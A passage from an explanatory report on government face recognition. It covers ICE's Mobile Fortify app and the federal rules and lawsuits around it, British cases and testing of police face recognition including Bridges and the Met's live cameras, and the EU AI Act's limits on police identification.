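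1,000 × 1,200,000,000 ÷ 4,000,000,000 = 300 with the larger.

As with Clearview's gallery, duplicate pictures could make the real numbers lower. Photographs of people struggling or looking down could make them higher.

How much an error matters depends on what agents do with the result. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said in 2025 that ICE officials had called a match a "definitive" determination of someone's status and had said an agent could then disregard evidence of citizenship, including a birth certificate. American police departments usually treat a match as a lead, at least in their written policies.

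### Three federal rules

Three federal rules should have forced DHS to examine the app before or soon after agents began to use it.

| Rule | Main requirement | Did DHS meet it? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-Government Act (2002) | A privacy impact assessment before an agency collects personal data with new technology | DHS relied on assessments of older systems | DHS's internal form from February 2025 |
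| DHS Directive 026-11 (2023) | Testing and approval; no enforcement action on a face match alone | Unclear, because DHS took the directive off its website before the launch | Archived web page |
| Budget office memorandum M-25-21 (2025) | Testing, an impact assessment, monitoring, training, a fail-safe and an appeal by April 3, 2026 | Not by January 2026; DHS reported monitoring in place by June | DHS's AI inventory |

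A privacy impact assessment is a study, normally public, of what an agency will collect, why, and how it will limit the harm. For Mobile Fortify, DHS completed only a privacy threshold analysis, a shorter form used to decide whether a new assessment is needed. A coalition letter published by EPIC (2025), a privacy group, objected that the app had no assessment of its own. Older assessments cover systems such as the Traveler Verification Service, which checks travelers who expect to show a passport, so DHS had no reason to consider street stops when it wrote them.

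ICE took the same shortcut with a version for local police. The form for that app marked a privacy impact assessment as required but listed three existing assessments as sufficient, according to Biometric Update's *ICE plans to give local police facial recognition app for immigration enforcement*. ICE's privacy office approved this arrangement for three years.

### The directive that left the website

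DHS Directive 026-11, issued in September 2023, barred the department from using face recognition for indiscriminate or wide-scale tracking, or to target people for exercising constitutional rights. It also set up a process for reviewing each use. In January 2025 the department published a report required by the directive. The report reviewed the performance of eight priority uses, based on direct testing and other evidence, according to Biometric Update's *DHS releases comprehensive report on use of face biometric systems*.

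DHS removed the directive from its website shortly after February 14, 2025, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS removes from website directive on face recognition and face capture technologies*. The removal did not itself repeal the directive, and in November 2025 EPIC still called it the most recent known DHS policy on face recognition. But agents, lawyers and the public could no longer tell whether it applied.

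The rule against acting on a match alone might not have helped the woman in Oregon anyway. When asked what had justified her arrest, the agent cited the possible match, her speaking Spanish, and her being with people who appeared to be noncitizens. Detroit's 2019 policy had a similar weakness.

### The budget office's deadline

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises federal agencies, issued its memorandum in April 2025. The memorandum defines an AI use as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to put the required safeguards in place or "safely discontinue" the use.

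DHS classed Mobile Fortify as high-impact. The inventory it published in January 2026 listed the app's testing, impact assessment, independent review, fail-safe and appeal process as in progress. The entry's answer on operator training repeats its answer on monitoring protocols. This did not yet violate the memorandum, because the deadline was April 3. But agents had already used the app for eight months on people who had no established way to contest a result.

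DHS had not posted an updated inventory by April 3 but did so in July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reported that the department had generally filled in the safeguards for high-impact uses. The new entry for Mobile Fortify is dated June 12 and still lists the app as deployed. It reports "sufficient monitoring protocols" but gives no results from them, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, asked what had happened to such uses between April and July. Either ICE had finished the work on time without telling the public, or it had kept using the app after it should have stopped.

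The memorandum also allows an agency's chief AI officer to waive a safeguard for a particular system. The officer must justify the waiver in writing and report it to OMB. No waiver for Mobile Fortify is publicly known.

Agencies can also reclassify a tool so that the safeguards don't apply. The January inventory listed 51 active uses as high-impact and 46 more that the memorandum presumes are high-impact but that DHS decided were not, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). One of the 46 is ELITE, a Palantir tool that pulls addresses from warrants and criminal records to help agents find people. DHS reasons that an address is not the principal basis for a decision. In the July version of the inventory, ICE moved its license plate tool back to "pilot" and deleted the safeguard fields, although the tool had been operational since September 2025.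 The memorandum exempts pilots if they are limited in scale and duration.

The inventory is still the best public source on the app, since it named NEC and revealed the unfinished tests. But DHS writes the entries itself, and outside checks have mostly concerned whether they are complete. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in February 2026 that the January inventory contained the required information. An earlier GAO report found that DHS did not verify whether the uses it listed were AI. DHS's inspector general found 66 uses that the department had left out of public reporting without a formal justification. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argue in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that DHS and ICE have not met even the Trump administration's minimal transparency standards.

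### Searches without training

GAO had already reported in September 2023 that seven law enforcement agencies in the Justice and Homeland Security departments had begun using face search services run by companies and nonprofits, including Clearview, without requiring any training. Staff ran about 60,000 searches with no training requirement in place. At the FBI, only 10 of the 196 people with access to one service had completed the bureau's recommended training.

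By April 2023, two of the seven agencies had begun to require training. DHS issued Directive 026-11, which set common rules for the department, in the same month as GAO's report. It removed the directive from public view 17 months later. GAO's findings concern commercial services, so they do not directly cover Mobile Fortify, which belongs to the government. The problem is the same, though, because the agent holding the phone has to judge whether two faces belong to one person.

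### Lawsuits by a state and by observers

The suit by Illinois and Chicago also challenges other conduct by immigration agents in the Chicago area, including using tear gas in residential neighborhoods and making arrests without warrants. In its claims about the app, the state cites DHS documents that let agents scan anyone they "encounter," and that person's associates, without suspecting them of being in the country unlawfully. Days later, Rivera, Markoff and colleagues (2026), in *Video shows immigration agents using facial recognition on minors*, reported that Border Patrol agents had scanned teenagers outside East Aurora High School.

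DHS called the suit "baseless." A spokeswoman said that enforcing federal law is a federal responsibility under the Constitution, according to Bloomberg Law's *Illinois, Chicago Sue Over ‘Menacing’ Immigration Tactics*. In the inventory, the department defends the app by saying that agents in the field have little information and would otherwise have to check several separate systems. The app is useful when a match is right, and it could spare a citizen with a valid record a longer detention. DHS has not published figures showing how often this happens.

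Other plaintiffs say agents used surveillance against people who were watching them. In July 2026, three observers of immigration enforcement sued DHS, alleging that it had illegally recorded them and revoked their trusted-traveler status, which speeds up border checks, according to Raw Story's *Trump DHS accused of scanning peaceful protesters' faces* (2026). Kimery's *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics* (2026) reports that records from a similar case in Maine show how ICE's data on a person can feed CBP's border screening. If the allegations are true, a photograph taken at a protest could affect someone's screening at an airport years later, even if the app identified them correctly.

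### Why state and city rules do not reach federal agents

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, federal law prevails over state law. Since *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), the Supreme Court has held that states may not regulate the federal government's operations unless Congress allows it. In *Johnson v. Maryland* (1920), the Court threw out Maryland's conviction of a mail truck driver who lacked a state driver's license. By the same reasoning, Maryland can require its own police to take state-approved training before they verify a face match, but it cannot require that training of an ICE agent in Baltimore. Illinois's biometric privacy act, which drove Clearview to settle, covers only private entities, so it does not apply to ICE.

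States can decide whether their police help enforce federal immigration law. Under *Printz v. United States* (1997), the federal government cannot order state officers to carry out a federal program, which is why Illinois could forbid its police to share plate records for immigration enforcement. This power may matter more as the app spreads. CBP released a version for local officers with delegated immigration powers in November 2025, and Cox (2026) reports in *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* that ICE plans to give such an app to possibly more than a thousand agencies. A state can keep the app off its police officers' phones by refusing to let them join the program.

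### When the department can waive its own rule

A revised DHS directive on AI took effect in September 2026. It kept a ban on improper large-scale surveillance and tracking but let the department's chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including the bans, according to *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026). Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology said the officer can issue a waiver without review by the privacy or civil rights offices, without telling Congress or the public, and with no expiration date. The waiver must be consistent with law, regulation and government-wide policy, but Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a legal research group, expects a capable official to find a justification anyway.

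That condition has some force because OMB's memorandum is government-wide policy, which DHS cannot cancel alone. But OMB, like DHS, answers to the president, and it can rewrite the memorandum or choose not to enforce it. Under *Accardi v. Shaughnessy* (1954), courts sometimes make agencies follow their own binding regulations. That principle offers little protection when an internal directive allows waivers, since an official who grants one has followed the directive.

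A federal statute is harder to avoid, but someone must be able to enforce it. In 2019 a federal appeals court held that EPIC had no standing to sue over missing privacy assessments for the census. Illinois's suit relies instead on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside agency actions that are arbitrary or exceed the agency's authority.

The Fourth Amendment still applies, and no official can waive it. Agents need reasonable suspicion to detain someone, even briefly. Photographing a face in a public place has traditionally not counted as a search, although a court could extend *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* to a scan that opens a person's government file. People have weaker remedies against federal agents than against local police. Robert Williams could sue Detroit's officers under a federal civil rights statute that has no equivalent for federal agents, and in *Egbert v.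 Boule* (2022) the Supreme Court refused to let a man sue a Border Patrol agent for damages directly under the Constitution. People can still bring certain claims against the government itself, including for false arrest. In deportation hearings, unlike criminal trials, the government can generally use evidence that agents obtained illegally.

ICE sent the app into the field while it was still in beta, according to House Democrats' *Mobile Fortify Fact Sheet*. Congress could write limits that DHS has no power to waive. In January 2026, House Democrats proposed confining the app to ports of entry and requiring the deletion of citizens' images. Senate Democrats went further with a bill that would bar ICE and CBP from using face recognition, according to Biometric Update's *Mobile Fortify*. Neither bill had become law by early December 2026.

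## Britain and the European Union: national rules for police face recognition

In the United States, limits on police face recognition come mostly from states, cities and the agencies themselves, and immigration officials can waive some of their own agencies' limits. In Britain, national laws on human rights, data protection and equality already bind the police. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal applied all three to live face recognition and ruled that South Wales Police had used it unlawfully. The European Union has since passed the AI Act, which bans most police use of live face recognition.

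### Edward Bridges and the van on Queen Street

South Wales Police put cameras on vans and poles at about 50 events from 2017 to 2019 and scanned around 500,000 faces, according to the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). Software from NEC, which also supplies the matching for Mobile Fortify, compared each face with a watch list of several hundred people. If it reported a match, an officer compared the two pictures and decided whether to send colleagues to speak to the person. The system deleted unmatched faces immediately.

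In December 2017, Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, says he came within ten feet of a police van using face recognition on Queen Street, a busy shopping street in Cardiff, and saw no sign about the technology beforehand. The police watchlist that day included 536 suspects, in effect everyone the force suspected of a crime. The software flagged ten people and was right about eight, and police arrested two. Bridges sued with the support of Liberty, a civil liberties group. He lost in 2019 but won his appeal on three of five grounds.

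One ground was the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Police may interfere with that right only "in accordance with the law," which means under published rules that predictably limit officials' choices. The judges accepted that a force's own published policies could count as law, but the South Wales force's policies did not settle who could go on a watch list or where police could put the cameras.

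The force allowed its list to include "persons where intelligence is required," which the judges said could cover anyone of interest to the police. Its policy described the kinds of events at which police had used the cameras but set no rule for where they could be used. The judges suggested that a rule on who could be listed might also settle where the cameras could be used, because police would normally choose a place where they had reason to expect people on the list.

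The data protection ground followed from this. British law requires an impact assessment before any use of personal data that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The force's assessment assumed that its cameras complied with Article 8. They did not, so the force had failed to assess the risks properly or plan how to reduce them.

Bridges lost his argument that scanning everyone was disproportionate. The judges considered the effect on each passer-by negligible and held that the number of people affected did not make it weightier. They were ruling on two particular days, so their reasoning applies less well to permanent cameras, which may scan the same commuter hundreds of times a year.

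### Why the force could not rely on its supplier

Bridges's third successful ground concerned the public sector equality duty. The Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. Bridges argued that the police had never found out whether NEC's software was biased, though he did not claim that it was.

His expert witness, the computer scientist Anil Jain, said he could not check for bias without knowing who was in the pictures used to train the software. An NEC manager replied that the precise makeup, scale and sources of the training data were commercially sensitive. He would say only that the data contained roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnicities. Jain said this was not enough to rule out bias.

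The police also offered an officer's review of 290 alerts, of which 208 were false. Of the false alerts, 98.5 percent concerned white people, and the officer concluded that he had seen no bias. But nobody knew how many white people had passed the cameras, because the system had deleted the unmatched faces. If nearly everyone in the crowd was white, nearly all the false alerts would concern white people even if the software wrongly flagged people from other groups at a much higher rate.

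The judges said that NEC's secrecy "may be understandable" but did not excuse the police, whose duty was "non-delegable." A public body that decides to use the software must make its own inquiries rather than rely on a supplier's assurance, and must obtain any information it lacks. Having an officer check each match was not enough either, because people also misidentify strangers.

The ruling did not require NEC to disclose its training data. The judges criticized the force for failing to check the software for bias "either directly or by way of independent verification." A laboratory can count false matches for each demographic group without seeing the training data, as NIST does, so a force can meet the duty if the supplier allows such tests. If the supplier refuses, the force would be wise to buy from another company.

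### Testing the software at each threshold

The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested NEC's face recognition software for the Metropolitan Police, London's main force, and South Wales Police, and reported its results in 2023. Computer Weekly reported that, at a similarity threshold of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, the software falsely matched one in 6,000 passers-by against a watch list of 10,000 pictures and one in 60,000 against a list of 1,000.

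Race made a clear difference at lower thresholds when researchers used a watch list of 178,000 pictures to provoke errors, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*.

| Threshold | False matches in the NPL's live test |
|---|---|
| 0.56 and 0.58 | Significantly more for Black people than for Asian or white people |
| 0.60 to 0.62 | Eight in total, with no statistically significant difference by race |
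| 0.64 and above | None |

ID Tech Wire reported that only one false match remained at a setting of 0.62 and that the software's default was 0.6. The Met could therefore get a result the laboratory called equitable without changing the supplier's setting. The Met now uses a minimum of 0.6 and typically 0.64, according to its *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*.

The finding of no significant difference at 0.6 is weak evidence against bias, because eight false matches are too few to reveal a moderate one. If Black people were twice as likely as white people to be falsely matched, a test with eight errors would usually miss it. The higher threshold gives better protection but misses more matches.

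### What share of alerts is right

A low false match rate does not guarantee that most alerts are right. Suppose police scan 50,000 faces with a false alert for every 6,000, and five people on the watch list walk past. The expected number of false alerts is

50,000 ÷ 6,000 = 8.3.

If the software spots all five listed people, the share of alerts that are right is

5 ÷ (5 + 8.3) = 38 percent.

So about three in five alerts would send officers to the wrong person, even though the software was wrong about only one face in 6,000. If it missed one of the five people, the share of correct alerts would fall to 32 percent. With the shorter list, the error rate was one in 60,000, so police could expect 0.8 false alerts. If the same five people were on that list, 86 percent of alerts would be correct.

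The result also depends on how many listed people are in the crowd. British Transport Police, who patrol the railways, spent £320,000 on a trial at London stations. Liang reported in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026) that they scanned more than 500,000 faces and got one false match and no arrests. The software's false match rate was very low, but by June, after 330,000 faces, its only alert had been wrong, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026).

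### London's cameras

The Met does much better than the worked example. In the year to September 2025 it scanned more than 3 million faces and received just over 2,000 alerts. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reported that ten were false and that police made 962 arrests. That is about one false alert per 300,000 faces, and more than 99 percent of alerts were correct. At the same rate of false alerts per face, the example's five listed people would account for 97 percent of alerts.

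The Met's system has improved greatly since 2020, when, according to South West Londoner, 87.5 percent of its alerts were false. Publicity can still confuse the error rate per face scanned with the error rate per alert. Ten false alerts are 0.0003 percent of the faces scanned but about 0.5 percent of the alerts, and an officer deciding whether to stop somebody needs the second figure.

Eight of the ten people falsely flagged were Black. About 14 percent of Londoners are Black, but the share among people scanned is unknown and may differ, because the Met does not use the cameras evenly across the city. Even if that share was 40 percent and the errors fell at random, the chance that eight or more of the ten would be Black is only about 1 percent. The software may not be the only cause, because Black people may also be over-represented on the watch list.

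Officers arrested none of the ten and did not stop four of them. But a false alert can do harm without an arrest. Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, was returning from a volunteer shift in February 2024 when the system wrongly matched him to someone on the list. Officers held him for 30 minutes, demanded his fingerprints and threatened to arrest him, although he had shown them several identity documents, South West Londoner reported.

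Thompson and Silkie Carlo, director of the privacy group Big Brother Watch, challenged the Met in the High Court. They argued that the force's policy still left officers too free to decide where to use the cameras, one of the faults in the South Wales policy. The court ruled for the Met in 2026. Police had written fuller policies since *Bridges*, and a court that accepts those policies as law may not object to how often police use the cameras.

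The Met has kept expanding its use of live face recognition. From October 2025 to March 2026, it tested fixed cameras on lampposts in Croydon, in south London. More than 470,000 people passed the cameras and police made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). The force planned to install permanent cameras on Oxford Street, the city's main shopping street, from December 2026, according to Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026).

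In *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the Home Office credits the Croydon trial with a 10.5 percent fall in crime in the area compared with the previous year, as well as with arrests. Without figures for similar places that had no cameras, it is impossible to say how much of the fall the cameras caused. The arrests are better evidence, since those arrested included people wanted for rape and kidnapping.

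Some correct alerts concern people whom police are not seeking to arrest. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, officers used the software to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching court orders or registration rules. Checking the other 79 may have been worthwhile, but a correct alert can still lead police to stop someone who has broken no rule that day, so the contents of the watch list matter as much as the accuracy of the match.

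### The search tool police knew was biased

Police in Britain also search recorded images, and the equality duty worked badly for these searches. Forces compare the images with more than 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database, which uses different software from the live cameras.

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police leaders learned in September 2024 that the database's software was biased. An NPL review had found more wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, raised the match threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. It reversed the decision a month later after forces complained about losing leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56 to 14 percent.

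The NPL's published test shows how the lower setting affected innocent people. The figures are the shares of searches that returned a false match when the person was not in the database.

| Person in the probe image | Searches with a false match |
|---|---|
| White | 0.04 percent, or 1 in 2,500 |
| Asian | 4.0 percent, or 1 in 25 |
| Black | 5.5 percent, or 1 in 18 |
| Black men | 0.4 percent, or 1 in 250 |
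| Black women | 9.9 percent, or 1 in 10 |

Raising the threshold presumably lost police some correct leads. Police have not published how many, so nobody can compare the crimes solved at the lower setting with the innocent people it put under suspicion. Police and the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, point out that a trained person checks each result, but the Court of Appeal had found that this safeguard did not satisfy the equality duty.

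*Bridges* would not automatically make the decision to lower the threshold unlawful. The judges called the equality duty one "of process and not outcome," so a body that has studied a bias rigorously may decide how much weight to give it. A person wrongly matched at the lower setting might have a stronger claim under a separate part of the Equality Act, which forbids discrimination itself.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, learned of the bias only in late 2025. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), Deputy Commissioner Emily Keaney called it disappointing that the office had not been told earlier, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police. In the *APCC statement on facial recognition evaluation report* (Preston, Lowe and colleagues), the elected commissioners who oversee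 local forces concluded that police had put the tool into use without adequate safeguards.

The Home Office said in December 2025 that it had bought a replacement algorithm with no statistically significant bias and would test it early in 2026, according to Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*. In November 2026 the Home Office said that forces could adopt a tested new algorithm from 2027. If this is the same product, police will have had the biased algorithm for more than two years after learning of the bias.

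### The statute Britain has promised

The government consulted on a law for police face recognition from December 2025 to February 2026. On November 4, the Home Office published the government's response, *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), which promises a statute and a single independent oversight body. The plan addresses each of the faults identified in *Bridges* to some degree.

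| Fault in 2020 | What the government proposes |
|---|---|
| No rule on where police may use the cameras | Use only when officers believe wanted people could be in the area |
| Policies that left officers too much choice | A legal code of practice for every force |
| No check for bias | Rigorous independent testing for bias by age, sex and race |

The new body could also ask a court for an injunction to stop a force from using the technology. The existing surveillance camera commissioner can encourage forces to follow a code but cannot enforce it.

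The rule on location may be weak. Wanted people "could be present" almost anywhere in a large city, so the phrase would rule out few busy streets unless the code requires specific evidence. The judges in *Bridges* had in mind reasonable grounds to think that people on the list would be at the location.

William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan but asked how the law would define necessity and proportionality, and whether the new body would have enough money. He also said that forces differed in how they used live cameras. The rules are to be part of the Police Reform Bill, which ministers had not yet introduced in Parliament as of November 17, 2026, according to his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026). Parliament's Home Affairs Committee then opened an inquiry into police technology and asked for evidence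 by February 3 (*New inquiry*, 2026).

Meanwhile, the government is spending £11 million to triple the number of camera vans. Parliament will therefore be writing rules for a system already in use, much as New York's inspectors reviewed tools that police had already adopted.

### The European Union's ban on live identification

The EU's AI Act of 2024 starts from the opposite position. Police may not use live face recognition in public places unless their country has passed a law allowing it, and that law may cover only three purposes:

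- searching for particular victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- finding a suspect in one of 16 listed kinds of crime, such as murder, rape or armed robbery, if it carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

A judge or an independent authority must approve each use beforehand. In an emergency, police may start without approval, but they must apply for it within 24 hours and, if refused, stop and delete the data. Police must also assess the effect on fundamental rights and report each use to the national data protection authority and the body that enforces the act.

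Much of what the Met does would be unlawful under these rules. Neither a general watch list of people wanted on warrants nor a routine check on registered sex offenders fits the exceptions. The rules would also have barred the alerts in New Orleans, where a private operator chose the names.

The act also bans AI systems that create or expand face recognition databases by untargeted scraping of the internet or security camera footage. Clearview AI built its gallery this way, and European regulators had already fined it for doing so. Because the ban targets building a database, a police force that only searched one would more clearly break data protection law than the act. Sweden fined its own police under data protection law.

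### Searches of recorded images wait until 2027

The act is looser on recorded images, and its duties for them do not yet apply. Those duties depend on the act's rules for "high-risk" systems, which were due to apply in August 2026 until an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them.

| Rule for police | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ban on live identification, with exceptions | In force since February 2025 |
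| Ban on building databases by untargeted scraping | In force since February 2025 |
| Approval for searches of recorded images | Postponed to December 2, 2027 |
| A record of each search, and annual reports to regulators | Postponed to December 2, 2027 |
| Registration in an EU database, in a section closed to the public | Postponed to December 2, 2027 |
| Confirmation of a match by two trained people, unless national law exempts police | Postponed to December 2, 2027 |

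The EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, also gave public bodies until August 2030 to make older systems comply, so some police software may be exempt from these duties for longer.

The approval rule has a large exception. Police will have to ask a judge or another authority for approval, within 48 hours at the latest, unless they are first identifying a potential suspect from objective facts directly linked to the crime. A search with a still of a shoplifter, like the one that produced Robert Williams's name in Detroit, would probably need no approval. The act also forbids decisions with legal consequences based solely on a match, but a similar rule in Detroit failed to protect Porcha Woodruff.

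Until then, EU data protection law allows police to process biometric data only where strictly necessary, and leaves national authorities to decide what that means. In October 2026, Crow's Nest carried a report that French police were using footage from 80,000 cameras to identify rioters. Such searches would be easier to review if police had to document each one and report the totals.

### Budapest and Prague

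Hungary soon tested the distinction between live and recorded searches. In March 2025 its parliament banned events that break a law against showing homosexuality to minors, a measure aimed at Budapest's Pride march. The law made attending a banned event a petty offense, with a fine of up to 200,000 forints (about €500), and let police use face recognition to identify people suspected of any petty offense.

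If police did this live, the AI Act would forbid it, because attending a march is not among the 16 kinds of crime and does not carry four years in prison. Police could argue that their searches are not live, because they send still pictures to a state forensic institute, which searches them afterward. But the act's definition of live identification includes "limited short delays," so that police cannot evade the ban by waiting a few minutes. It does not specify how long such a delay can be. For a marcher, a search made during the march seems equivalent to a live one, while one made a week later probably counts as recorded.

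Huge crowds marched on June 28, 2025, and police later said they would not penalize the participants. As a result, no fine reached a court that could have ruled on the delay. The threat of identification can keep people away from a protest even if police never run a search, and a rule enforced only after a search does little to prevent this.

The ban had a more direct effect in Prague, where Czech police had used face recognition cameras at the city's airport since 2018. They kept the cameras running after the ban took effect in February 2025 but switched them off that August. Iuridicum Remedium, a Czech digital rights group that had campaigned against the system, credited the AI Act. The Czech Republic had passed no law to use the ban's exceptions, so the police had no legal basis for keeping the cameras on.
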